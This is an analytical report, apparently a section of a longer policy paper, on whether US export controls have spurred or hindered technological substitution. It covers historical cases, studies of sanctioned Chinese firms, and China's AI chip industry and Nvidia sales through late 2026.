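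Hoffner cites the early tests as evidence that Europe and China were building up their space industries regardless of American export controls. The two systems do show that governments will pay a great deal to protect themselves against a cutoff that has not happened. But BeiDou took twenty years to cover the world, so they are not evidence that countries can replace a foreign technology quickly. Everyone, including BeiDou's builders, could keep using GPS in the meantime.

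The United States did block computer sales. According to Lewis, it limited exports to China by processing speed in the 1990s, but buyers could get around the limit by combining slower chips, and officials had to keep raising it as ordinary chips improved. In 2015 it refused to let Intel supply new processors for Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that was then the fastest in the world. It also put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on the Entity List.

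In June 2016 China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, a supercomputer with Chinese-designed processors that cost about 1.8 billion yuan (roughly $270 million). It entered the TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, in first place and was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2. Many commentators took this as proof that the refusal had backfired.

The 2015 refusal probably came too late to have started the work, though it may have brought the project more money and attention. Designing a processor takes years, and an earlier chip from the same ShenWei family was already running a Chinese supercomputer in 2011. TaihuLight was also weaker than its ranking suggested. On HPCG, a test that depends more on moving data than on arithmetic, it was slower than the older Tianhe-2, which used Intel chips.

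Tianhe-2, the machine the refusal targeted, gives a better idea of the effect. Its engineers had planned to upgrade it in 2015, but they had to develop Chinese accelerator chips instead. The upgraded machine did not enter the ranking until 2018, and it still used its old Intel processors alongside the new chips. China gained its own chip design as a result, but the upgrade came about three years late.

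### Soviet computing under CoCom

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep military and dual-use technology, including computers, from the Soviet bloc. It lasted until 1994, and its members eventually included Japan, Australia and most of NATO. The Soviet Union therefore had few other places to buy this technology, unlike buyers of satellite parts in the 2000s.

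In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy the System/360, a family of computers that IBM had announced in 1964. Its factories began producing the first copies in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Soviet chipmakers had the same problem when they copied chips. The historian Chris Miller argues that the strategy guaranteed they would stay behind, because the industry they were copying moved too fast.

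It is hard to say how much of the gap the embargo caused. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) cites a 1978 estimate that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The estimate came from Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export controls and so had a stake in the answer. Philip Hanson, in a more detached study, concluded only that the embargo had "probably" delayed Soviet military development.

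Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economic system mattered more. Soviet agents and smugglers obtained a lot of Western technology, but Soviet industry was bad at turning it into products and spreading it between factories. In 1982 the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let Soviet engineers catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits, but civilian industry gained much less.

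Some purchases had a lasting effect. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers, which investigators traced to milling machines from Toshiba in Japan and Kongsberg in Norway. A few machines were enough because each could make propellers for years. A computer industry needs better equipment every few years, so an occasional smuggled shipment helps it less.

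Lind and Mastanduno expect the present controls to work less well against China, whose companies have been good at absorbing and improving on foreign technology. They also point out that the Soviet Union remained a serious military threat for four decades with inferior computers.

### Why some countries found substitutes and others did not

Four factors seem to explain most of the contrast between these cases. The table compares the cases on each factor, and its last two rows cover China's current situation with AI chips and models.

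| Technology | How hard to copy | Is a weaker version useful? | Home market | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French cotton spinning | Fairly hard without experienced workers | Yes | Large and protected | Few |
| Satellites | Hard, but Europe already made them | Yes | Modest | Several |
| Encryption | Easy | Yes, if stronger than the American export version | Growing quickly | Many |
| Satellite navigation | Hard and expensive | Yes | Governments paid | Russia |
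| Supercomputer processors | Hard | For some calculations | Governments paid | Few |
| Soviet computers | Hard | For many military uses | Large, but with little competition | Few |
| AI chips | Very hard | Yes, at a higher cost | Very large | Few |
| AI models | Moderately hard | For most everyday uses | Very large | Several |

Encryption was easy to copy because the valuable part was published mathematics. Chips are much harder to copy. A company that knows exactly what Nvidia's latest chip does may still be unable to manufacture it, because that requires special equipment and years of practice, as spinning did in 1790. Lewis regards most American export controls as failures, but he makes an exception for controls on the designs of military jet engine components, which protected the know-how needed to make those components.

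The usefulness of a second-rate substitute depends partly on how quickly the best version improves. A slightly inferior communications satellite still relays television for fifteen years, but Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading AI systems grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. At that rate, if a country took three years to assemble what it needed to build today's best model, the leaders would by then be spending between 8 and 43 times as much on theirs. Soviet engineers had the same problem with the System/360.

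A large home market helps chipmakers because they need customers who will buy their early, inferior chips. Chinese chipmakers have far more such customers than Soviet chipmakers did, and companies such as Huawei compete for them. A government can take the place of these customers when it needs only one supercomputer or one set of navigation satellites, but this would be much harder with the millions of chips that an AI industry uses.

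The presence of other suppliers had the biggest effect on how quickly alternatives to a withheld technology appeared. European satellite makers and German software companies could offer alternatives within a few years because they already had most of the necessary skills. No country outside the United States sells AI chips that match Nvidia's in both quality and quantity. In this respect, the chip controls are more like CoCom than the satellite rules, as long as the allies that make chip manufacturing equipment keep cooperating.

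Chinese chipmaking therefore faces the same technical obstacles as Soviet computing but has a much better economy behind it. The closest historical match may be the upgrade of Tianhe-2, where the substitute arrived years late and still depended partly on foreign parts. These comparisons probably make substitution look easier than it is, because people remember successes like the Turkish drones that followed an American refusal to sell, which Lewis also cites, and rarely notice when a country quietly gives up on a technology.

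AI models have more in common with encryption. Researchers publish many of the methods, a developer can train a model on another model's outputs, and anyone can download an open-weight model. A company that uses AI to answer customers' emails can replace a withdrawn American model within days. It can also avoid American models because they might be withdrawn, as satellite makers avoided American parts.

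The resemblance does not extend to the most demanding tasks, because training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. In the July 2026 tests of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3, one benchmark tested whether models could exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers. The best closed models gained full control in about 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did not gain full control in any.

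## What do studies of sanctioned Chinese companies find?

The US Entity List now names more than a thousand Chinese organisations, but most Chinese companies are not on it, so economists can compare listed companies with unlisted ones. They cannot do this when a restriction covers a whole country. They have also studied an older rule that restricted particular products. Some of these studies find that sanctioned companies do more research, and others find that they do less. None measures progress in AI models, so they are only indirect evidence about AI laboratories.

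### Comparing changes

Most of the studies use difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much the sanctioned companies changed after the restriction, then subtract the change at similar unsanctioned companies over the same years.

Suppose a group of companies filed 100 patents a year before sanctions and 120 a year afterwards, while a similar unsanctioned group went from 100 to 133. The sanctioned companies filed 20% more patents than before, but about 10% fewer than if they had kept pace with the others.

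Like Jin and colleagues' comparison of Chinese and American developers, the method works only if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Researchers cannot check this directly, but they can check whether the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years. They can also use matching, which means choosing comparison companies that closely resemble the sanctioned ones.

### The 2007 rule on military uses

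*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 US rule on goods with both civilian and military uses. The rule required American exporters to get a licence if they knew, or should have known, that certain goods were going to a military use in China. The draft covered 77 product categories, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped 18 of them after a review. The study compares Chinese companies that had imported goods in the 59 restricted categories with companies that had imported goods only in the dropped ones.

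The affected companies' imports of restricted products from the United States fell by about 90% relative to the comparison group. Their imports of those products from all countries fell by 55%, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the lost US supply. By the same comparison, their research spending rose by 49%, their patent applications by 41% and their number of active inventors by 30%. Patents on technologies related to the restricted products rose by 65% and patents on other subjects by 42%, so the companies were doing more than developing substitutes for the restricted products. Their sales fell by 3.4%.

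Chinese suppliers of the restricted types of product also filed more than four times as many related patents, but they started from almost none, so the increase came to about one extra patent a year for every 14 suppliers. Liu and colleagues had to identify the suppliers from tax invoices for 2014, seven years after the rule. A company that won its customers by inventing a substitute would look as if it had been their supplier all along, which could exaggerate the effect.

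The study has an unusually good comparison group, because BIS had seriously considered restricting both sets of products. But BIS considered the products' military uses and whether China could buy them elsewhere, so its choice between them was not random. When Liu and colleagues matched companies on size, growth and past research, the increase in patents remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant.

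### Companies on the Entity List

The Entity List targets named companies rather than particular products. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank study, identified 182 Chinese companies on the list in a global patent database. Its main estimate compares companies added between 2013 and 2019 with matched unlisted companies that were in the same sectors and had similar patenting histories. The listed companies' patent applications fell by 9.9% relative to those of the matched companies, and by 14.0% when frequently cited patents were given more weight.

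The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. After they were listed, these companies named fewer American inventors on their patents. Listed companies without such partners showed no significant decline, and by some measures they filed more patents than before. The decline was also smaller among companies that already held many patents.

This suggests that losing research partners did more damage than losing American goods. However, the US Justice Department began its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in the same period, and it may have discouraged some of these partnerships independently of the sanctions. Cao and colleagues accounted for changes that affected a whole sector, but the campaign may have affected companies with American partners the most.

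Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, used company accounts instead of patents. They work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Their sample covered 149 listed companies from 2012 to 2024. On average, listing reduced a company's revenue by 58%, workforce by 33% and total assets by 36%. It had no significant effect on profit or on the solvency ratio, a measure of a company's ability to meet its long-term debts.

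The fall in revenue is surprising, because the Entity List restricts what a company can buy, not what it can sell. Albertson and colleagues suggest that the companies' products may have become worse without American parts, that customers may have avoided them as risky, or that they may have been unable to fill their orders. The estimated fall grew from 35% in the first year to 82% after five years, but only companies listed before 2020 had been on the list that long. The sample also excluded companies with fewer than three years of accounts after listing, so it provides little evidence about how many companies closed.

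Other studies find that listing increases research. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that R&D intensity at publicly traded manufacturers rose by 16.58% in the year after the controls. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found that companies on China's stock markets spent more on research and applied for more patents after they were added to the Entity List. The increase came mainly from companies with strong competitors and high costs. Albertson and colleagues cite four more recent papers with similar results.

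R&D intensity usually means research spending as a share of revenue, so it rises if revenue falls and the research budget stays the same. If revenue fell by more than about 14%, a 16.58% rise in intensity would mean that the company was spending less on research than before. Albertson and colleagues' estimate of the fall in revenue in the first year is well above 14%, although it comes from a different sample.

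### More patents and lower profits

Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, used patent citations to measure how far the two countries' technologies have separated. Their scale runs from complete decoupling, where Chinese and American patents never cite each other, to complete integration, where they cite foreign work as often as domestic work. They found that the two countries had been growing more integrated since 2000, while China's dependence on American technology had declined since about 2009.

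Chinese companies in more decoupled sectors filed more patents, but they had lower profits, productivity and market value. Han and colleagues think these companies were spending money on "reinventing the wheel". In a 2022 draft of the paper, they also found that China tended to depend more on American technology in a field two years after that field became more decoupled. One possible reason is that Chinese companies fell behind when a new wave of technology arrived, then had to import it.

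These results concern separation in general, which can come from Chinese policy as well as American restrictions. Han and colleagues also examined the Entity List. They found lower profits and less innovation both at companies on the list and at downstream companies, which build on the listed companies' technology. Upstream companies, whose technology the listed companies use, became more productive and did more original research. Cao and colleagues likewise found that patent counts rose modestly upstream and fell downstream, although they used Han and colleagues' method of tracing the links between companies.

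| Study | Companies affected | Compared with | Research or patents | Business results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of products restricted in 2007 | Importers of products dropped from the draft rule | Research spending up 49%, patents up 41% | Sales down 3.4% |
| Cao and colleagues | Companies on the Entity List | Matched unlisted companies | Patents down 9.9%, or 14.0% when weighted by citations | Not measured |
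| Albertson and colleagues | Companies on the Entity List | Similar unlisted companies | Intangible assets, which include patents, down 61% | Revenue down 58%, no significant change in profit |
| Han and colleagues | Chinese companies in more decoupled sectors | Companies in less decoupled sectors | More patents | Lower profits, productivity and market value |

The increase in Liu and colleagues' study and the decrease in Cao and colleagues' may both be real. The 2007 rule cut off certain products but left companies free to work with American researchers, while being added to the Entity List put a company's whole relationship with its American partners at risk. Listed companies that had no American partners behaved more like the importers in the study of the 2007 rule.

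The two teams also counted different kinds of patents. Liu and colleagues included utility models, a type of Chinese patent that gets a less rigorous examination, while Cao and colleagues counted only invention patents. This cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Liu and colleagues also found an increase in invention patents that the Chinese patent office granted.

The studies disagree less about business results. None of the three that report them found that the affected companies sold more or earned more. If the companies did put more effort into research, it had not paid off commercially within the years studied.

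### Are the comparison companies really comparable?

Companies on the Entity List differed from their peers before BIS listed them. In Albertson and colleagues' data, they had average revenue of about 700 million yuan (roughly $100 million) before listing, against 142 million for other companies in the same industries. Matching them with more similar companies raised the comparison group's average to 578 million. But matching cannot account for information that BIS uses and researchers cannot see, such as intelligence about a company's military work. A listing might look less harmful than it was if the company had a large military contract on the way and would have grown quickly regardless, or more harmful than it was if the company drew attention at the height of its success and would have slowed down anyway.

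A restriction can also affect the companies that researchers use for comparison. Cao and colleagues found that unlisted Chinese companies in the same technical fields filed fewer patents too. If the listings cut patenting by 17% at the listed companies and by 8% at the comparison companies, a researcher would report a fall of only about 10%.

The comparison can instead overstate the loss to China when unlisted companies take over a listed company's customers. Each sale that moves widens the difference twice, as a loss for the listed company and a gain for its rival, though China as a whole has lost nothing. Albertson and colleagues also could not tell whether listed companies had moved business to new, related companies that were not on the list. The 58% fall in revenue is therefore not a reliable measure of what the Chinese economy lost.

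Government money also complicates the results. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* attributes part of the extra research to subsidies and finds a stronger effect at state-owned companies. Liu and colleagues found that private companies drove the increase after the 2007 rule, but their sample contained very few state-owned ones. If a subsidy was a response to the listing, it is part of the listing's effect on that company, but the government might otherwise have spent the money on another company's research. Albertson and colleagues cite a study of Russia in which state support raised the revenue of sanctioned companies while other companies found it harder to borrow.

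A more basic limitation is that the method misses any benefit or harm that listed and unlisted companies share. If American restrictions persuaded the Chinese government to increase research funding for every company, comparing the two groups would not reveal the increase. These studies can show that listed companies did worse than unlisted ones, but adding up their results does not give the effect on China's research as a whole.

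### What patents and research budgets leave out

Chinese applicants filed fewer than 140,000 patent applications a year in the 1990s and nearly 1.6 million in 2022, according to Cao and colleagues. Chinese local governments have often paid companies to file patents, so subsidies may explain part of the rise. Chinese patents have also improved. Their share of the world's most-cited 1% of patents, counting those granted through the main American, European and international systems, rose from 0.2% in 1998 to about 8% in 2020.

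Patent citations are a better guide to quality than patent counts, but restrictions may distort both. A company that loses American partners may get fewer citations because fewer foreign engineers come across its work, even if its inventions are as good as before. A company that loses foreign customers has less reason to patent abroad. And a company that fears further sanctions may keep inventions secret, which would reduce its patents even if it did as much research as before.

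A rise in research spending shows only that a company is putting in more effort, some of which may go into replacing parts it used to buy. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the extra research after 2007 led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity.

### What the controls cost American suppliers

The restrictions also hurt the companies that had been selling to China. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, found that American suppliers stopped selling to the restricted Chinese companies, as the government intended. But the suppliers struggled to find new customers in the United States or in friendly countries, and they lost about $130 billion in market value. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds*, the average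 affected supplier lost $857 million, and suppliers were also less likely to take on other Chinese customers, for fear that these might pass the goods on to a restricted company.

A fall in market value reflects what investors expect a company to lose over many years, so the $130 billion fall does not mean that research budgets shrank by that amount. Crosignani and colleagues also found that the suppliers' profits and employment fell and that banks lent them less. Their Chinese customers found new suppliers in China and in other countries.

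CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no harm to innovation at thirty semiconductor companies, all from the United States and allied countries. It is therefore not evidence on whether sanctions help the companies they target. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites the study as a sign that controls strengthened the companies they affected. Because the citation appears in a passage mostly about how Chinese companies adapted, a reader could easily take the thirty companies to be Chinese.

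CSIS used Chinese companies' own statements to investors to identify which of them the October 2022 chip controls had affected. In the two years after the controls, the affected companies spent 68% more on research than in the two years before, while the others spent 27% more. Patent data for that period were not yet available. After an earlier restriction, the 2019 listing of the Chinese company Huawei, patent filings rose by 21% at affected companies and 12% at the others. Research spending rose by about 30% in both groups after that listing.

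The controls probably did not cause the difference in research spending after 2022. They covered advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, so the affected companies were the ones that gained most from the AI boom, as CSIS points out. CSIS also chose the thirty companies from a stock index as of September 2024, which would leave out any that had done badly enough to drop out by then. The study does show that the leading suppliers could lose Chinese sales and still raise their research budgets. Crosignani and colleagues looked at American suppliers in all industries since 1997, and few of those suppliers had a boom to make up for lost customers.

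## Have chip controls helped or hindered China's own chip industry?

American controls shield Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei from competition with Nvidia's best products. But they deny Chinese factories the most advanced manufacturing tools. Since December 2024, they have also denied them high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that supplies an AI chip with data. By 2026 Huawei could not meet demand for its AI chips.

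### A larger share of the home market

Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time (quoted in ChinaTechNews, *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). Huang was campaigning against the controls, but nobody doubts that Nvidia dominated. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34% of China's data-centre AI chip market and Huawei had 28%, according to the research company IDC (TechNode, *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026).

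Nvidia shipped 678,000 of these chips in the six months, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also lists four smaller Chinese suppliers with a combined 19% of the market (*英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%*, 2026). Nvidia's half-yearly shipments therefore fell by about 530,000 while Huawei's rose by at most 270,000, so Huawei replaced about half of what Nvidia lost. Smaller companies filled some of the rest. One of them, Biren, increased its half-yearly revenue from about $9 million to $184 million (Hart, *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, 2026).

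Sources disagree about which company is now ahead. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Huawei executive Eric Xu says the company's Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, and Epoch AI has also put Huawei first. IDC counts chips regardless of how powerful they are. It did not say which Nvidia products it had counted, or whether they included the B200 and B300, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. If most of Nvidia's shipments were weaker chips, Huawei could already be supplying more computing power.

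An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that Huawei used this protection to expand its research and production, and that its executives openly acknowledge the part American policy played. Huawei has grown more ambitious. In September 2026 it said that the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum*, in the state-run Global Times). But it admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The protected market therefore mainly gives Huawei confidence that it can sell whatever its suppliers can produce in later years.

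### What Chinese factories can make

In 2019, before the United States restricted any AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactured the Ascend 910 for Huawei. American restrictions then cut Huawei off from TSMC, so Huawei moved production to mainland China, and by 2022 it was making the 910B, a slight improvement on the original. The think tank ITIF (2025) cites this as evidence that the controls sped China up. It could equally be evidence of delay, because Huawei spent about three years getting back to roughly where it had been, while Nvidia released the A100 and the H100.

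Huawei's main manufacturer is now SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC has never been able to buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. It prints the finest layers in several passes on older machines, and each extra pass takes time and can introduce errors. SMIC can make "7-nanometre" chips this way, a generation TSMC introduced in 2018, but it would have to throw away many more faulty chips to go further. TSMC's capacity for more advanced generations is more than 11 times Huawei and SMIC's total 7-nanometre capacity, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), and TSMC is already moving to 2 nanometres.

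SMIC does not publish its yield for Ascend chips, meaning the share of chips on each silicon wafer that are usable, and outside estimates vary widely. Rhodium Group, a research company, treats 50% as the optimistic case for 2027. Its scenarios for that year range from about 1.2 million Ascend chips to more than 6 million. The high scenario also assumes that Ascend gets twice as large a share of SMIC's capacity as in the low one, so the low scenario implies a yield of only about 20%. By comparison, Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025.

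The chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. Hart roughly estimates that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025 and 2026, runs language models at 60% to 70% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Hart also estimates that it is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300 at the low-precision arithmetic that newer systems use. Huawei partly compensates by connecting hundreds of chips into one system, but Rhodium Group reports that this system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's equivalent for the same computing power. The extra energy use matters little in China, which has enough spare electricity, but it makes the systems harder to sell abroad.

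Memory may limit China's AI chip production more than processors do. Each AI chip needs several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a shortage of HBM would limit how many chips Huawei could finish, even if it had enough processors. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make about 85% of the world's HBM, and the American company Micron makes the rest. Chinese chip designers have been using up stocks they bought before the ban. The Chinese memory maker CXMT aims to begin mass production of HBM3, the type used in the H100, in 2026, but Rhodium Group considers its ability to do so unproven. Huawei is also developing its own memory, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

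Existing factories are also vulnerable because they run mostly on foreign machines that need spare parts and regular servicing. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing restricted machines in China. Rhodium Group expects the machines to deteriorate and eventually fail without this maintenance.

### Nvidia's chips for China

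Nvidia responded to the October 2022 controls by designing chips that stayed just within the limits. The H800, which DeepSeek used, was an H100 with slower connections to other chips. BIS banned exports of the H800 to China in October 2023, and Nvidia then offered the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but more and faster memory. That made it poor for training models but good for running them, because a running model spends much of its time fetching data from memory.

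In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, a requirement that cost the company $5.5 billion, according to ITIF. In July the administration said it would approve sales after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from them. But by then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security weaknesses in the H20, and officials were discouraging companies from buying it.

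In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers a much better chip, the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. The licence terms that followed in January 2026 required independent testing in the United States and capped shipments to China at half of Nvidia's American sales, according to Tech Policy Press. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so the testing requirement meant sending them through the United States, where the government charged a 25% tariff. The US government eventually approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

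This time the Chinese government held up the sales. In July 2026 officials told companies they could buy a limited number of H200s to train models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, but should run the models on Chinese chips. The first deliveries came in August. Each company's American licence is understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which have to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

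By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. Kress did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

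Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, published by AsiaOne, 2026). That seems too low for a stockpile of 600,000 chips. If Nvidia had sold them all in that quarter, they would have cost only $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200. Either Nvidia sold most of them at another time, or the 600,000 figure, which came from two unnamed people, is too high.

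### Would more sales have kept China dependent?

Huang and others argue that the United States should sell China chips to keep it dependent on them. They say Chinese engineers would keep writing software for Nvidia's products, and Huawei would lose the revenue it needs to improve its own. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes this as the view of one of two camps in Washington. The other camp wants to use the American lead in compute while it lasts.

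The argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American suppliers assumes that the Chinese government would let the chips in. In 2026 it admitted a small number for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and tried to reserve the market for chips that run models for domestic suppliers. Under a quota like this, an extra H200 probably takes little business from Huawei, which cannot fill its existing orders, but it gives a Chinese laboratory computing power that no Chinese company could have supplied. The United States would be giving up some of its lead for very little Chinese dependence on its chips.

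But the refusals came after three years of restrictions, so they do not show what the Chinese government would have done if sales had never stopped. By the time Huang won permission to sell the H200, officials had turned to promoting domestic chips, according to the Associated Press story that ChinaTechNews republished. The newsletter AI Central argues that each American reversal showed Chinese planners that Washington could cut off the supply again at any time. A steady supply of somewhat outdated chips from 2022 onwards might have left Huawei with fewer customers and the government with less reason to intervene.

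Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the American rules. By comparison, IDC's figures imply that Chinese and foreign suppliers together shipped only about two million data-centre AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. If officials let these cards in, many Chinese developers will still be using Nvidia's software in 2027. The refusals are therefore good evidence that the government will limit dependence on foreign chips for training, but much weaker evidence that China no longer needs Nvidia.

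China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) attributes Nvidia's decline to both American restrictions and Chinese import approvals, which makes the market figures harder to interpret. Some of Huawei's protection now comes from the Chinese government and would probably continue if the United States dropped its controls.

### Smuggled and rented chips

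ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled and rented chips provide about half of China's compute. As a result, Chinese laboratories lost less computing power than regulators intended. The controls also gave Huawei less protection from foreign competition, because a company that can rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia has less need to buy Huawei's Ascend chips at home.

The supply has not been large enough to end the shortage. At the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) on the unofficial market in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier, according to a Reuters source. Sellers wanted more than 20 million yuan for a server with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling there. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026) also conclude in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*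 that China cannot make enough advanced chips for its own companies.

Unlike smuggling chips, renting them out was generally legal, because BIS had long treated remote computing as outside its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The practice drew attention when American officials investigated Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, for supplying compute to Chinese customers. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other organisations in Southeast Asia to the Entity List. A much broader rule had come into force on 19 November.

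### The November 2026 rule

The rule requires suppliers to have a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese.

BIS defines a large amount as more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 can perform about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. A data centre would cross the threshold by renting about 760 H200s to Chinese companies, far fewer than a laboratory would use to train a frontier model.

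BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several small sites. The licence requirement also applies if an owner moves existing chips from permitted customers to Chinese ones. Data centres that were already renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster expects disputes over the rule's statements about earlier rental deals, and considers the legal status of those deals contestable.

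BIS also began requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States can still send chips to their own data centres in these countries without a licence, but the exporter must report the shipments.

Another part of the rule concerns foreign factories that make chips for Chinese designers. In 2024 a laboratory took apart a Huawei AI chip and found a processor from TSMC, which was not supposed to be supplying Huawei. BIS responded in January 2025 by telling factories to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip. Factories could overcome the presumption in several ways, such as showing that the chip was too simple to be a restricted one. The November rule narrows these options for factories and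 the companies that package and test chips, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

The rule will make it harder for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips abroad, which should bring Huawei more customers. It also leaves Chinese designers more dependent on SMIC, whose capacity to make advanced chips is already too small. Rhodium Group estimates that strictly enforcing the rule and ending both smuggling and H200 licences could double the American advantage in compute in 2027. But enforcement is uncertain, because data-centre operators have to find out who really owns their customers and how much compute each one uses.

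### What China had already begun

The Chinese government set up its first national chip fund in 2014, with about 139 billion yuan. The following year it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that aimed for 70% self-sufficiency in basic components and materials by 2025. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC were both founded in 2016. A second fund followed in 2019 with about 204 billion yuan, and a third in 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion).

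The government has set up a fund every five years, so it would probably have set up the third in 2024 even without the controls, though critics often cite it as a reaction to them. The third fund is about as large as the first two together, and the controls may have made it larger. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls made the whole effort more urgent and better coordinated, while limiting China's access to the best technology in the short term.

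The clearest effect of the controls was to move Chinese internet companies toward domestic AI chips. Eight years of industrial policy before 2022 had given them little reason to buy these chips while Nvidia sold better ones, and they began buying them in large numbers only when Nvidia's became scarce. The AI boom came at the same time and would have increased sales of Chinese chips even without controls, but it alone would not explain why Nvidia's shipments to China fell while its sales elsewhere rose sharply.

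Some parts of the industry have advanced much further than others, as these figures from Rhodium Group show.

| Part of the industry | China's position | Effect of the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Older types of chip | 40% of world production in 2025, up from about 17% in 2015 | Slight |
| Flash memory, for storage | YMTC had 13% of the world market in early 2026 | YMTC has been on the Entity List since 2022 |
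| Ordinary working memory (DRAM) | CXMT has over 16% of world capacity, up from 10% in 2024, and is two to three years behind the leaders | Limits on advanced tools |
| Advanced processors | Stuck at 7 nanometres, with low yields | Severe limits on tools |
| High-bandwidth memory | Mass production planned for 2026 | Ban on imports and limits on tools |

Chinese companies have done best where the controls interfere least, which suggests that the controls hold them back. But the restricted products are also the hardest to make, so China would probably have been furthest behind in these anyway.

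American controls hardly touched older chips, yet China's share of world production of these chips more than doubled in ten years, helped by subsidies, self-sufficiency targets and demand from its car and electronics factories. This makes it hard to credit the controls with all the growth in other parts of the industry. CXMT also benefited when Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron moved capacity to HBM for the AI boom, which made ordinary memory scarce and raised its price.

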